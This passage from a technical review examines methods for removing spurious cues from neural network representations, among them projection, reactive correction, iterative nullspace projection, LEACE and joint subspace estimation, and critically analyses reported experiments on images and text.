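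Anders and colleagues released this work as a preprint in 2019 and published it in a journal in 2022. In one test of the augmentative variant, they coloured 20% of the images of a single handwritten digit and left the rest white. The networks trained on these images were about 99% accurate on test images with the same mix. When every test image was coloured, the accuracy of some networks fell to 10%, which means they gave the same answer for nearly every image. After fine-tuning with the colour spread over all digits, every network did almost as well on fully coloured test sets as on ordinary ones.

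They also fine-tuned VGG-16, a standard image network, on 100 ImageNet classes. To separate the effect of the artifacts from that of extra training, they gave a comparison network the same amount of training without added artifacts. When they put a jigsaw pattern over every test photograph, the comparison network's accuracy collapsed, while the corrected network kept about 50%. Correction also clearly helped with a Chinese watermark from photographs of cartons, but it made almost no difference for a watermark from garbage trucks, which had barely lowered accuracy before correction. Accuracy on the original photographs did not visibly decline in any of these tests.

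The evidence for projection is weaker. On coloured digits, it improved accuracy when the test images contained the colour, though the results varied widely. As a control, Anders and colleagues projected out random vectors, and accuracy fell sharply. This is surprising, since projecting out a random direction should barely change anything. The random vectors may not have had length one, in which case the formula is not a projection and can magnify the part along the vector. If so, this control provides little evidence about whether the estimated direction was special.

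Most of the other tests of projection by Anders and colleagues are partly circular. They added $v$ to the representations, rather than adding an artifact to the photographs, and then projected $v$ out. The projection largely undoes the change whether or not $v$ is related to the artifact.

The skin-lesion experiment by Anders and colleagues shows the problem. In ISIC 2019, coloured plasters occur only beside melanocytic nevi (ordinary moles). Adding the plaster vector at a late layer lowered the mean probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11, and projection restored it to about 0.96. But projection also raised this probability from 0.38 to 0.83 at the input layer, where they concluded that the vector did not represent the plasters. These figures also come from the training images. More encouragingly, heatmaps of three unaltered photographs showed that the network relied less on the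 plasters and more on the moles after projection at the late layer.

A test on Adience, a set of face photographs, does include results on unaltered test images. The network predicted gender with 94.0% accuracy and used shirt collars as evidence that someone was a man. Projection at a late layer had mixed effects:

| Changes after projection | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers that became right | 8.4% | 3.1% |
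| Share of right answers that became wrong | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Overall accuracy fell because the network started with far more correct predictions than incorrect ones. If it was equally accurate on men and women before the edit, these rates imply a gain of about 0.1 points for men and a loss of about 0.7 points for women. That would be a poor outcome for an edit meant to make the predictions fairer. A likely reason is that Anders and colleagues estimated the collar direction only from photographs of men. In photographs of women, that direction sometimes responded to long hair or a pearl necklace.

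### Why clean images suffer

Because the edit applies to every image, it weakens any core feature that overlaps with $v$. The overlap can come from the examples used to estimate $v$. Anders and colleagues tried to remove rounded picture corners, which their network associated with stoles (a kind of shawl). Every example with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole. When they projected out the direction at a late layer, the network relied less on the stole and more on the corners.

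The overlap can also come from the network. Bareeva and colleagues measured how far clean skin-lesion photographs extend along the direction for light reflections. The values varied, though they would have been nearly the same if the direction encoded only reflections. Photographs with pale skin or white patches scored high, and those properties may be relevant to the diagnosis.

Projecting out even a perfectly estimated direction can cause damage if the model needs the cue to recognize other classes. In the earlier example of striped hurdles and zebras, a single projection can't remove stripes for horses and keep them for zebras.

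To correct for several artifacts at once, Bareeva and colleagues put their directions into the columns of a matrix $V$ and compute

$$a' = a - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top (a - z),$$

where $z$ is now the mean of images with none of the artifacts. The inverse keeps the edit from subtracting twice what two directions share. Each additional direction removes another dimension from the representation.

They tested this on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated cartoon birds, and on ISIC 2019. For a two-class version of FunnyBirds, they added a green box to a third of the class 0 training images and changed the labels of those images to class 1, so that the box would make a network answer "class 1". A ten-class version had up to ten different background objects in half of the class 0 images and in no others. The lesion photographs contained plasters, skin markings and reflections. This table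 gives accuracy on clean images before and after projection:

| | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, green box | 98.8% → 40.1% | 98.8% → 59.9% | 99.4% → 91.6% |
| Birds, ten objects | 93.3% → 3.6% | 91.8% → 4.6% | 86.6% → 10.7% |
| Skin lesions, three artifacts | 83.3% → 61.0% | 79.5% → 63.8% | 85.3% → 51.5% |

The damage may be worse than these figures indicate. Bareeva and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of each class that the network finds. In five of the nine cases, both accuracy and F1 match those of a network that gives the same answer for every image. On skin lesions, for example, the edited EfficientNet-B0 has an accuracy of 51.5% and an F1 score of 8.5%. A network that labelled every lesion a melanocytic nevus, and so never detected a melanoma, would also have an F1 score of 8.5% averaged over the eight classes.

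After projection, ResNet-18's scores match those of a network that always predicts class 0. This would explain its 100% accuracy on birds with a green box, since all the test birds with a box belong to class 0.

The two-coordinate model suggests why. The green-box direction overlapped with the difference between the classes, and clean class 1 birds lay further along it than clean class 0 birds. Bareeva and colleagues computed $z$ from class 0 birds only, so the edit moved class 1 birds towards class 0. This doesn't explain every collapse, since VGG16's scores on the same task match those of a network that always answers "class 1". With ten objects, the overlap was very strong. In EfficientNet-B0, one object's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the mean direction of a class whose images never contained that object.

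### Correcting only some images

If projection damages clean images, one remedy is to avoid applying it to them. Bareeva and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2024, called *reactive correction*. The network first processes an image as usual, and a rule then determines which artifacts, if any, to remove. If the rule selects any, the later layers run again on the projected representation. Otherwise, the original prediction is kept.

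The rule for when to apply the edit can depend on the predicted class, on whether a detector finds the artifact, or on whether the artifact was relevant to the prediction according to a heatmap. It can also depend on which of several known strategies the network appears to have used, or on an expert's judgement. The experiments test only rules based on the predicted class, a detected artifact, or both. For skin lesions, the edit removed plasters and skin markings when the model predicted melanocytic nevus, and skin markings and reflections when it predicted benign keratosis. The detectors were linear classifiers trained on the same layer as the edit.

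Requiring both conditions preserved most of the accuracy on clean images. On skin lesions, ResNet-18 scored 83.0%, VGG16 79.2% and EfficientNet-B0 84.4%, all within a point of the unedited networks. On birds with ten possible objects, ResNet-18 and VGG16 lost no accuracy, and EfficientNet-B0 lost 3.2 points.

But an edit that almost never takes effect would also preserve clean accuracy. On birds with the green box, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 scored 27.3% and 6.1% under both conditions, the same as without an edit.

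ResNet-18's accuracy on these birds rose from 12.1% to 97.0%, which is only weak evidence that the corrected network can still classify birds. Projection apparently made it predict class 0 for any image, and every test bird with a box belonged to class 0. Assigning class 0 whenever the detector finds a box would do just as well without using any information about the bird. Adding class 1 birds with green boxes to the test set would show whether the corrected network still classifies them correctly.

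The test set in which every skin-lesion photograph has an added reflection is more informative, because it includes all the classes:

| Accuracy with a reflection added (%) | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1 | 20.1 | 57.9 |
| Every image projected | 45.1 | 56.8 | 51.7 |
| Correction if the predicted class matches | 59.5 | 47.7 | 65.7 |
| Correction if a detector finds the artifact | 46.2 | 27.6 | 59.8 |
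| Correction if both conditions hold | 50.3 | 27.4 | 63.0 |

Using the predicted class gave the most consistent gains, of 7.8 to 27.6 points. Bareeva and colleagues write that reactive correction beats the unedited network throughout this test, but ResNet-18 with the detector alone is an exception.

Unconditional projection did best on VGG16, though its score of 56.8% is only about five points above what always answering "melanocytic nevus" would score. VGG16 also had the most accurate reflection direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the actual change in the representation, compared with 0.62 for ResNet-18 and 0.66 for EfficientNet-B0. Projection therefore leaves about 39% of the length of that change in VGG16 and more than 75% in the other two. With only three networks, this is at most suggestive evidence that projection works better when the direction is more accurate. Bareeva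 and colleagues estimated these directions from pairs of photographs with and without the artifact, which someone correcting a real network may not have.

The best condition depends on how common the artifact is. For EfficientNet-B0, using the predicted class loses 6.7 points on clean images and gains 7.8 on marked ones, so it helps overall only when more than about 46% of images have a reflection. Requiring both conditions loses 0.9 points and gains 5.1, so it helps overall when more than about 15% do. For ResNet-18, using the predicted class causes no measurable loss on clean images.

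On lesion photographs with naturally occurring artifacts, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 58.9% with either the predicted-class condition or both conditions. Some loss is expected when an artifact usually agrees with the label, because the network loses a useful cue. But ResNet-18 and VGG16 lost no accuracy under the same conditions. The percentages imply a test set of only about 56 such photographs, so EfficientNet-B0's drop corresponds to 14 more errors.

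### When the condition misfires

A clean image that the detectors flag by mistake suffers the full damage of the projection. On skin lesions, projecting every image lowered EfficientNet-B0's clean accuracy by 33.8 points, while projecting only the images the detectors flagged lowered it by 1.8 points. If the loss is proportional to the number of images edited, the detectors flagged about 5% of clean images.

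Missed artifacts seem to have been a bigger problem. With a reflection on every photograph, unconditional projection improved VGG16 by 36.7 points, but projecting only when a detector found an artifact improved it by just 7.5. By the same reasoning, the edit ran on only about a fifth of the photographs. This is a rough estimate, because the unconditional edit also removed the directions for plasters and skin markings. Even so, a reflection detector that scored 93.4% on held-out data should have triggered the edit far more often.

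The detector's test data may explain part of the discrepancy. It could contain up to five clean photographs for every one with a reflection. With that mix, a detector that never flags a reflection would be 83% accurate, and one that scores 93.4% could be missing about 40% of reflections. The detector had also learned from natural reflections, which may look different from the added ones. Before using reactive correction, it would be better to measure false alarms and missed artifacts separately.

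A condition based on the predicted class can also fail when the prediction is wrong. If a network mistakes a zebra for a horse, the rule suppresses the stripes, which are the best evidence that the animal is a zebra. If an artifact changes the prediction to a class that isn't on the list, the rule does nothing. Checking whether the artifact was relevant to the prediction might avoid some of these failures, but Bareeva and colleagues left that for future work.

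Artifacts that vary in strength, such as the watermarks that Delzer and Bender use, would be even harder, because a detector needs a cut-off. Their 2026 comparison tests projection only in its unconditional form, leaving out reactive correction because it had appeared too recently.

Even a perfect detector would protect only clean images. In the two-coordinate model with the mixed direction and $z = 0$, a marked image at (1, 1) still loses about 94% of its class evidence, because the edit removes the core feature along with the cue.

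## Erasing every linear trace of a concept

Projecting out one direction can also remove too little, because the cue may still be readable from the remaining directions. In the earlier example of shared noise, the representation is $h = (n,\; b + n)$, with noise $n$ and a cue $b = \pm 1$. Projecting out the best linear classifier's weight vector, $(-1, 1)$, leaves both coordinates equal to $n + b/2$. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5, a new linear classifier can still identify the cue in 84% of images.

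### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced *iterative nullspace projection* in 2020. As Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) describe it in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, the method trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects the representations onto the classifier's *nullspace*, the directions that don't affect its output. It repeats both steps on the projected representations until a new classifier can no longer predict the concept.

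In the example, the second classifier uses the direction $(1, 1)$. Projecting out this direction too sets every representation to $(0, 0)$, so the method erases the cue only by deleting $n$ as well. Losing $n$ would be serious if it encoded something useful, such as the shape of a bird.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found that iterative nullspace projection also removes more dimensions than necessary from BERT, a language model with 768-dimensional representations. They tried to remove each word's part of speech, a concept with 18 categories. After 20 rounds, the projection had removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common category. Their own method, *least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE), removed 17 dimensions in a single step, which is enough because the differences between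 18 category means span at most 17 dimensions.

### The theorem behind LEACE

For a cue with two values, let $q = 1$ for images that have it and $q = 0$ for the rest. Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear classifier can predict $q$ with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if

$$\operatorname{Cov}(h, q) = 0.$$

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is convex. The covariance is proportional to the difference between the mean representations of images with and without the cue, so it is zero exactly when those means are equal.

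The proof has two halves. In the first, the two groups have equal means, so any linear score $w^\top h + c$ has the same average in both. Under a convex loss, the average loss over each group is at least the loss at that average score (Jensen's inequality). The classifier therefore does no better than one that gives every image the average score.

Now suppose a constant guess is the best that a linear classifier can do under cross-entropy. It gives every image the probability $p$, the share of images with the cue, and has $w = 0$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ must be zero at that point, since otherwise a small change in the weights would reduce the loss. That gradient is

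$$\mathbb{E}[(p - q)\,h] = -\operatorname{Cov}(h, q),$$

so the covariance must be zero.

The theorem applies to a linear classifier's loss, but not to its accuracy. Suppose some coordinate is 0 for every image without the cue, −1 for 90% of images with the cue, and 9 for the other 10%. Both means are 0, so a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy learns nothing from this coordinate. But if half the images have the cue, a classifier that predicts the cue whenever the coordinate is below −0.5 is right for 95% of all images.

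### The formula and the smallest change

LEACE replaces $h$ with

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean representation, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the representations, and $W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$, where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse whenever one exists. Multiplying by $W$ *whitens* the data, so that every direction has variance one and no two coordinates are correlated. In whitened coordinates, $P$ projects onto the direction of the representations' covariance with the cue. Then $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and the edit subtracts the result from $h$.

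With a two-valued cue, an invertible $\Sigma$ and $c = \operatorname{Cov}(h, q)$, this simplifies to

$$r(h) = h - c\; \frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}.$$

The fraction uses the weights of a linear discriminant, which cancel shared noise, to estimate how much of the cue an image contains. The edit then subtracts that amount along $c$, the direction of the difference of means. LEACE therefore uses both earlier estimates of the bias direction: the classifier weights to measure the cue and the pattern to subtract it.

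In the shared-noise example, the discriminant recovers $b$ exactly, and LEACE subtracts it from the second coordinate:

| Edit | Result | Accuracy of a new linear classifier on the cue | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(n,\; b+n)$ | 100% | 0 |
| Nullspace projection, one round | $(n + b/2,\; n + b/2)$ | 84% | 0.5 |
| Nullspace projection, two rounds | $(0,\; 0)$ | 50% | 1.5 |
| Projecting out the difference of means | $(n,\; 0)$ | 50% | 1.25 |
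| LEACE | $(n,\; n)$ | 50% | 1 |

LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change to $h$ of any edit that multiplies $h$ by a matrix, adds a constant and brings the covariance to zero. The theorem only requires the matrix to send $c$ to zero, which leaves open where the edited points end up. LEACE uses this freedom to keep them close to the originals, whereas an orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point of a given subspace. The same edit remains optimal if one rescales the coordinates or gives some of them more weight. However, a small change in representation space can still alter many answers if it lies along a direction that the network relies on heavily.

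Holstege and colleagues proved that this optimality makes no difference in one common case, when engineers retrain the final linear classifier without a penalty on large weights. Any two projections that remove the same directions then lead to identical predictions. For example, the results $(n, 0)$ and $(n, n)$ in the table contain the same information. A smaller change can matter when the classifier stays fixed, when retraining includes such a penalty, or when more layers follow.

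### What the guarantee leaves out

Suppose a coordinate is 0 without the cue and equally often +1 or −1 with it. Its mean is 0 in both cases, so LEACE changes nothing, yet its absolute value shows exactly whether the cue is present. A later layer can compute that value from two *ReLU* units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. The cue may therefore become linearly readable again one layer after an edit in an intermediate layer.

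Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer in order, fitting each edit to the representations produced by the earlier edits. They tested this "concept scrubbing" by removing parts of speech from language models. The prediction loss of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An earlier linear method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24, which they attributed to extra collateral damage. After scrubbing, each layer can still use nonlinear traces of the concept in its input.

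The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that on new data, the squared distance between the group means in whitened coordinates grows in proportion to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the number of images used for fitting.

This effect can be large. Delzer and Bender's symmetric dataset has 800 faces, half with faint and half with opaque watermarks. If the representation has 512 dimensions and the cue was strong before the edit, the squared distance remaining between the two groups' means is roughly $512 \times (1/400 + 1/400) \approx 2.6$, so the means are still about 1.6 standard deviations apart. With normally distributed noise, the best linear classifier would identify the watermark in about 79% of new images. Finding that classifier would take many more labelled images, but a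 network trained before the edit might already rely partly on the same direction.

He and colleagues point out that a linear classifier is guaranteed to fail on the data used to fit LEACE, so its failure there is not evidence of erasure. In their experiments on faces and chest X-rays, they fit the edit on one set of people, train classifiers to recover the concept on a second set, and test those classifiers on a third.

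### Erasing nonlinear traces

Hiding a concept from every possible classifier is much harder. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that doing so without destroying other information is computationally intractable, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives an upper bound on how much information can survive. Let $X$ be the original representation, $A$ the concept and $Z$ the edited representation, which depends on $A$ only through $X$. Mutual information $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another, and entropy $H$ measures uncertainty, both in bits. Perfect erasure means $I(Z; A) = 0$, and in that case

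$$I(Z; X) = I(Z; X, A) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X \mid A) = I(Z; X \mid A) \le H(X \mid A).$$

The edit can preserve at most the uncertainty about the representation that remains once the concept is known. Suppose there are only four equally likely representations, one for each combination of bird and background in Waterbirds. A representation then carries two bits of information, and erasing the background leaves at most one. An edit reaches this limit if it gives all waterbirds one new representation and all landbirds another, regardless of background.

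But the limit doesn't guarantee a useful result. Another edit could merge waterbirds on land with landbirds on water, and waterbirds on water with landbirds on land. This edit also erases the background and preserves one bit, but that bit only shows whether the bird and background match. A classifier could not use it to tell a waterbird from a landbird without knowing the background.

The paper gives an explicit edit that reaches the bound when the groups' distributions are the same apart from the order of their values. In that case, each group's representations map one-to-one onto a shared set. If the distributions differ in other ways, the edit has to map some representations at random, which loses more information. In tests on synthetic three-dimensional points, iterative nullspace projection and LEACE preserved a lot of information but left the concept readable. Two earlier nonlinear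 methods erased the concept but squeezed the points into a small region. The paper's edit erased the concept and reached the bound when the distributions matched.

It also revealed less than the other methods when the researchers removed gender from word vectors and religion from GPT-4 text embeddings. The theory assumes a finite set of possible representations with known probabilities. The researchers had to estimate those probabilities for the real embeddings, which they acknowledge is difficult with little data. It would probably be even harder with a few hundred skin-lesion photographs.

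Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, take a more practical approach called density matching. They learn an orthogonal projection that makes the groups' entire distributions similar, rather than just their means. For edited representations $x, x'$ from one group and $y, y'$ from the other, the projection minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)], \qquad k(x, y) = e^{-\|x - y\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}.$$

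The function $k$ measures similarity, so the total is large when representations resemble others from their own group more than those from the other group. The total is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The researchers average over several values of $\sigma$ and choose how many dimensions to keep. The method works better after an orthogonal version of LEACE has removed the linear traces.

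They tested it on BERT representations of about 400,000 short biographies, erasing gender and then predicting each person's occupation. Small neural networks made both kinds of prediction:

| Edit | Dimensions kept | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE, then density matching | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE, then density matching | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
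| Density matching alone | 10 | 58.8% | 53.4% |
| KRaM, an earlier nonlinear method | – | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Guessing | – | 53.5% | 33.5% |

With 150 dimensions, gender is almost unreadable, but accuracy on occupation is 14.5 points lower. Some loss is unavoidable because gender and occupation are correlated. Density matching did less well at erasing a race label from tweets. With 15 dimensions left, a classifier recovered the label 57.2% of the time, compared with 53.7% for KRaM, and predicted sentiment with 70.2% accuracy, compared with 73.9% for KRaM. Saillenfest and Lemberger explain that a linear projection must remove many dimensions when the network encodes a concept nonlinearly. All of their tests use text, so it is unclear how well density matching would work on images.

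### Recovering a suppressed feature

Researchers can train a network to stop outputting a feature instead of erasing it from the representation. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, September 2026) tests whether this removes the feature, using small networks that compress 16 input features into four numbers and reconstruct them. Each feature is present in about a tenth of the inputs. The researchers made two features, A and B, point in opposite directions in the compressed representation. They then trained the network to output nearly zero for B while reconstructing the other features, without changing how it encodes them.

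The score for recognizing B is the chance that the network's output for B is higher for a random input with B than for one without, so 0.5 means guessing. Across 100 networks, the mean score after suppression was 0.505. Restoring only the bias term of B's output to a value saved before suppression raised the mean score to 0.815. The output is $\operatorname{ReLU}(s + b)$, where $s$ is a weighted sum of the representation and $b$ is the bias. Suppression had made $s + b$ negative for almost every input, so the output was nearly always zero, even though $s$ still tended to be higher when B was present.

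Recovery was incomplete, as the restored output detected only 35.5% of inputs with B at a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms. Replacing $s + b$ with its absolute value also made the output larger, but the score fell to 0.159 because the output was now higher for inputs without B. A larger output therefore doesn't by itself show that a network recognises the feature again.

Restoring the bias worked less well, or failed, in other networks (means over 30 networks each):

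| Network | Score before suppression | Score after restoring the bias |
|---|---|---|
| A and B in opposite directions, encoder fixed | 0.853 | 0.820 |
| Encoder learned in advance, then fixed | 0.795 | 0.658 |
| Extra layer that could change during suppression | 0.787 | 0.538 |
| Encoder that could change during suppression | 0.853 | 0.501 |

In the last case, B's contribution to the representation shrank to about 1% of its original length. A linear classifier could barely detect it (0.511), but one based on decision trees still scored 0.722, down from 0.931. Adding a little noise to the representation reduced the tree-based score to 0.502, so in practice B had almost disappeared from these networks.

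Training only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on B, shrank B's contribution just as much. B was independent of those features, so its contribution only made their reconstruction less accurate. A spurious cue might not shrink in the same way, because it helps the network predict the labels in the training data.

Samanta and colleagues also applied LEACE to the networks with A and B in opposite directions. This reduced the score for B to 0.502 but raised the mean squared error for A from 0.020 to 0.044. Suppressing B's output left the error for A unchanged. No linear edit can delete one of two exactly opposite directions and keep the other. If the directions are only nearly opposite, a linear edit can do this, but it has to magnify some representations, by a factor of at least 2.3 when the cosine similarity between the directions is −0.9.

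### Unreadable or unused

These experiments distinguish between preventing a cue from being decoded from the representation and preventing the network from using it. A network cannot use a cue that its later layers cannot decode, but a perfectly decodable cue may still have no effect on the network's answers.

To be robust, an image classifier only has to give the same answer when the background changes and the bird does not. Making the background unreadable from its representations is a stricter requirement that may damage core features, as it damaged A in the small networks. That risk is worth taking when other people will train their own models on the representations. In a case studied by He and colleagues, hospitals share representations of X-rays and want to hide part of a patient's treatment history.

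LEACE does not guarantee that even a linear final layer will ignore the cue, because it equalises only the average representations of images with and without it. For example, a watermark might raise the score for "church" by 2 in half of the photographs and lower it by 2 in the other half. Its average effect would be zero, as the theorem requires, but it may still change many answers. Comparing the scores for each photograph with and without the watermark would reveal these changes.

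Retraining a classifier can also make it resume using a cue. In another test on biographies, Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between the shares of women and men classified correctly in each occupation. Applying LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the occupation classifier on the edited representations, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158. LEACE had equalised the mean representations of women and men across all biographies but not within each occupation, so the refitted classifier could still use the differences within occupations.

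## Erasure when the bias and the label are correlated

LEACE equalises the average representations of images with and without a cue. If the cue predicts the class, those averages differ partly because the two sets contain different proportions of each class. For example, most images with water in the background show waterbirds, so equalising the averages affects information about both the bird and the background.

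### LEACE in the two-coordinate model

In the two-coordinate model, the class $s = \pm 1$ and the cue $b = \pm 1$ agree in 95% of images and have a correlation of 0.9. The covariance of $h = (s, b)$ with the cue is $(0.9, 1)$, and LEACE reduces to

$$r(s, b) = (s - 0.9b,\; 0).$$

Images whose cue agrees with the class end up at $\pm 0.1$, and the others at $\pm 1.9$. The sign still gives the class in all four groups, but the margin in the majority groups shrinks from 1 to 0.1. Suppose each original coordinate also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise in the remaining coordinate then has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{1 + 0.9^2} \approx 0.67$, nearly seven times the majority margin.

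This table gives the accuracy of new linear classifiers trained after each edit. The last column counts both values of the cue equally.

| Edit | Class, majority groups | Class, minority groups | Cue, all images | Cue, within one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 81% | 99% | 98% |
| LEACE | 56% | 99.8% | 50% | 91% |
| Deleting $b$ only | 97.7% | 97.7% | 93% | 50% |

LEACE reverses the bias because the remaining coordinate, $s - 0.9b$, gives the background a negative weight, so water now counts as evidence against a waterbird. A classifier trained on the original coordinates does worse on the minority groups, but one trained after LEACE does worse on the majority groups, where it is barely more accurate than guessing. With a weaker correlation of 0.5, accuracy on the majority groups would fall only to 81%.

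This problem follows from the goal of equal averages, so a better formula cannot avoid it. Suppose a linear score is $d$ points higher for waterbirds than for landbirds on either background. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of waterbirds among images with water and $\pi_0$ their share among images with land. The mix of classes alone would make the average score $(\pi_1 - \pi_0)d$ higher on water than on land. For the averages to be equal, a bird of either class must score that much lower on water than on land. In the model, this difference is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, the gap between 1.9 and 0.1.

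### The same reversal in real images

He and colleagues observed this effect in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The class was pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the cue was a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat it. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without a tube. The representations came from RAD-DINO, a model pretrained on chest X-rays.

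He and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random X-ray with a pneumothorax above a random one without. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.731. When cases were compared with X-rays that had neither a pneumothorax nor a tube, AUROC was 0.063 higher for treated cases than for untreated ones before the edit, and 0.194 lower afterwards. A small neural network's AUROC fell by only 0.021, so most of the information about the disease was still present in a nonlinear form.

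The size of the loss is also predictable. Let $\beta = \pi_1 - \pi_0$, and suppose the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread, with the two classes $\Delta$ standard deviations apart. For positive $\beta$, the probability of ranking a waterbird on water above a landbird on land falls from $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt{2})$ to

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

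where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. He and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes and four pretrained models. Using only measurements from before the erasure, they explained 92% to 96% of the variation in how much worse a linear classifier became at comparing images with different cue values. Most of these pairs were weakly correlated and lost little. For the chest X-rays, the prediction was somewhat too pessimistic, with a loss of 0.146 compared with an actual 0.128.

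The effect is much larger on Waterbirds. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) took representations from a ResNet-50 not trained on Waterbirds and reduced them to 128 dimensions. A linear classifier of bird type had a worst-group accuracy of 56.5%. After they applied LEACE, a new linear classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 13.7%, although overall accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 85.7%.

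The worst group after the edit must be one of the two groups of waterbirds. If it were a group of landbirds, the classifier would have made more than 1,900 errors in that group alone, but it made only about 830 in total. Based on the two-coordinate model, the group is probably waterbirds on water. Landbirds on land have an equally small margin, but they make up 73% of the training images, so a classifier with little evidence will usually get them right by predicting "landbird".

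LEACE makes the smallest change that equalises the averages, but this did not protect the worst group. Pont and Garth found that the representations before and after the edit were still about 85% or 86% similar on a standard measure, where 100% means identical apart from rotation and scale.

### Why a cue detector also uses the class

Iterative nullspace projection has a similar problem, because it relies on classifiers that detect the cue. Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that such a classifier is likely to use other features, even when the cue's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Removing the classifier's direction can then destroy features needed for the main task.

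For example, suppose the majority images lie at $(s, b) = (1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, while the minority images have unusually distinct backgrounds and lie at $(1, -3)$ and $(-1, 3)$. A classifier that uses only $b$ identifies the background perfectly, but its boundary is 1 away from the majority images. A classifier that uses $s + b$ is also perfect, and its boundary is $\sqrt{2}$ away from every image. Training that favors a wide margin therefore gives the bird as much weight as the background.

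Projecting out this direction moves both kinds of majority image to $(0, 0)$, where they are indistinguishable. The minority images move to $(2, -2)$ and $(-2, 2)$ and remain easy to classify. A second round of projection would also remove the difference between the two kinds of minority image.

*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern on Waterbirds. After iterative nullspace projection, LEACE or a related linear method, classifiers did much worse on majority images than on minority ones. In one example, a classifier labeled a waterbird as a landbird, and a heatmap showed that it had based this prediction on the water.

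Even removing exactly the right feature can lower accuracy. Khani and Liang (2021) show this in *Removing Spurious Features Can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* for linear models with more features than training examples. Many sets of weights fit such data perfectly, and training selects the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. Removing a spurious feature changes which set training selects, and therefore the predictions for images unlike those in the training data.

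For example, let the correct output be $y = z_1 + z_2 + z_3$ and the cue be $c = z_1 + z_2 - z_3$, and suppose $z_2$ and $z_3$ are both zero in every training example. In training, $z_1$ and $c$ are then identical and both equal $y$. The smallest weights that fit the data are one half on each, which gives the prediction

$$\tfrac{1}{2}z_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}c = z_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}z_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}z_3.$$

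Without the cue, the prediction is $z_1$. In a group where only $z_2$ differs from its training value, removing the cue doubles the error, from half of $z_2$ to all of it. In a group where only $z_3$ differs, removing it cuts the error by a third, from 1.5 times $z_3$ to $z_3$. The cue was informative for the first group but misleading for the second. Khani and Liang show that accuracy can fall in this way even when the cue and the label are balanced in the training data.

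### Estimating the class and the cue together

Holstege and colleagues' remedy is *joint subspace estimation*, which jointly trains one linear classifier for the class and another for the cue, and requires their weight vectors to be perpendicular. In the two-coordinate model, this places the vectors along the two axes. Tilting the cue vector towards $s$ would improve the cue classifier's fit, but the class vector would then have to tilt away from $b$, which would worsen the class classifier's fit by more.

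Real representations need several directions for each concept, so the method uses two nested loops:

1. The inner loop finds a class direction, projects it out and fits both classifiers again. It stops when it finds no further class direction.
2. The outer loop takes the cue direction found in what remains, deletes it from the original representation and restarts the inner loop.
3. The search ends when a new cue direction fails either of two statistical tests. It must predict the cue better than always guessing the more common value, and it must predict the cue better than it predicts the class.

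The second test is the main protection for core features. A direction stays in the representation if birds differ more along it than backgrounds do, even when it also predicts the background.

Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50 on versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with correlations of different strengths, reduced the last representation to 300 dimensions and applied each edit. They then trained a new linear classifier and measured its worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs, on test images without the correlation. Joint subspace estimation did better than the other edits on both datasets and was competitive with methods that reweight the training images. Its accuracy fell as the correlation increased, but less than that of the other methods. Heatmaps for Waterbirds suggest that the classifier trained after this edit relied mostly on the birds.

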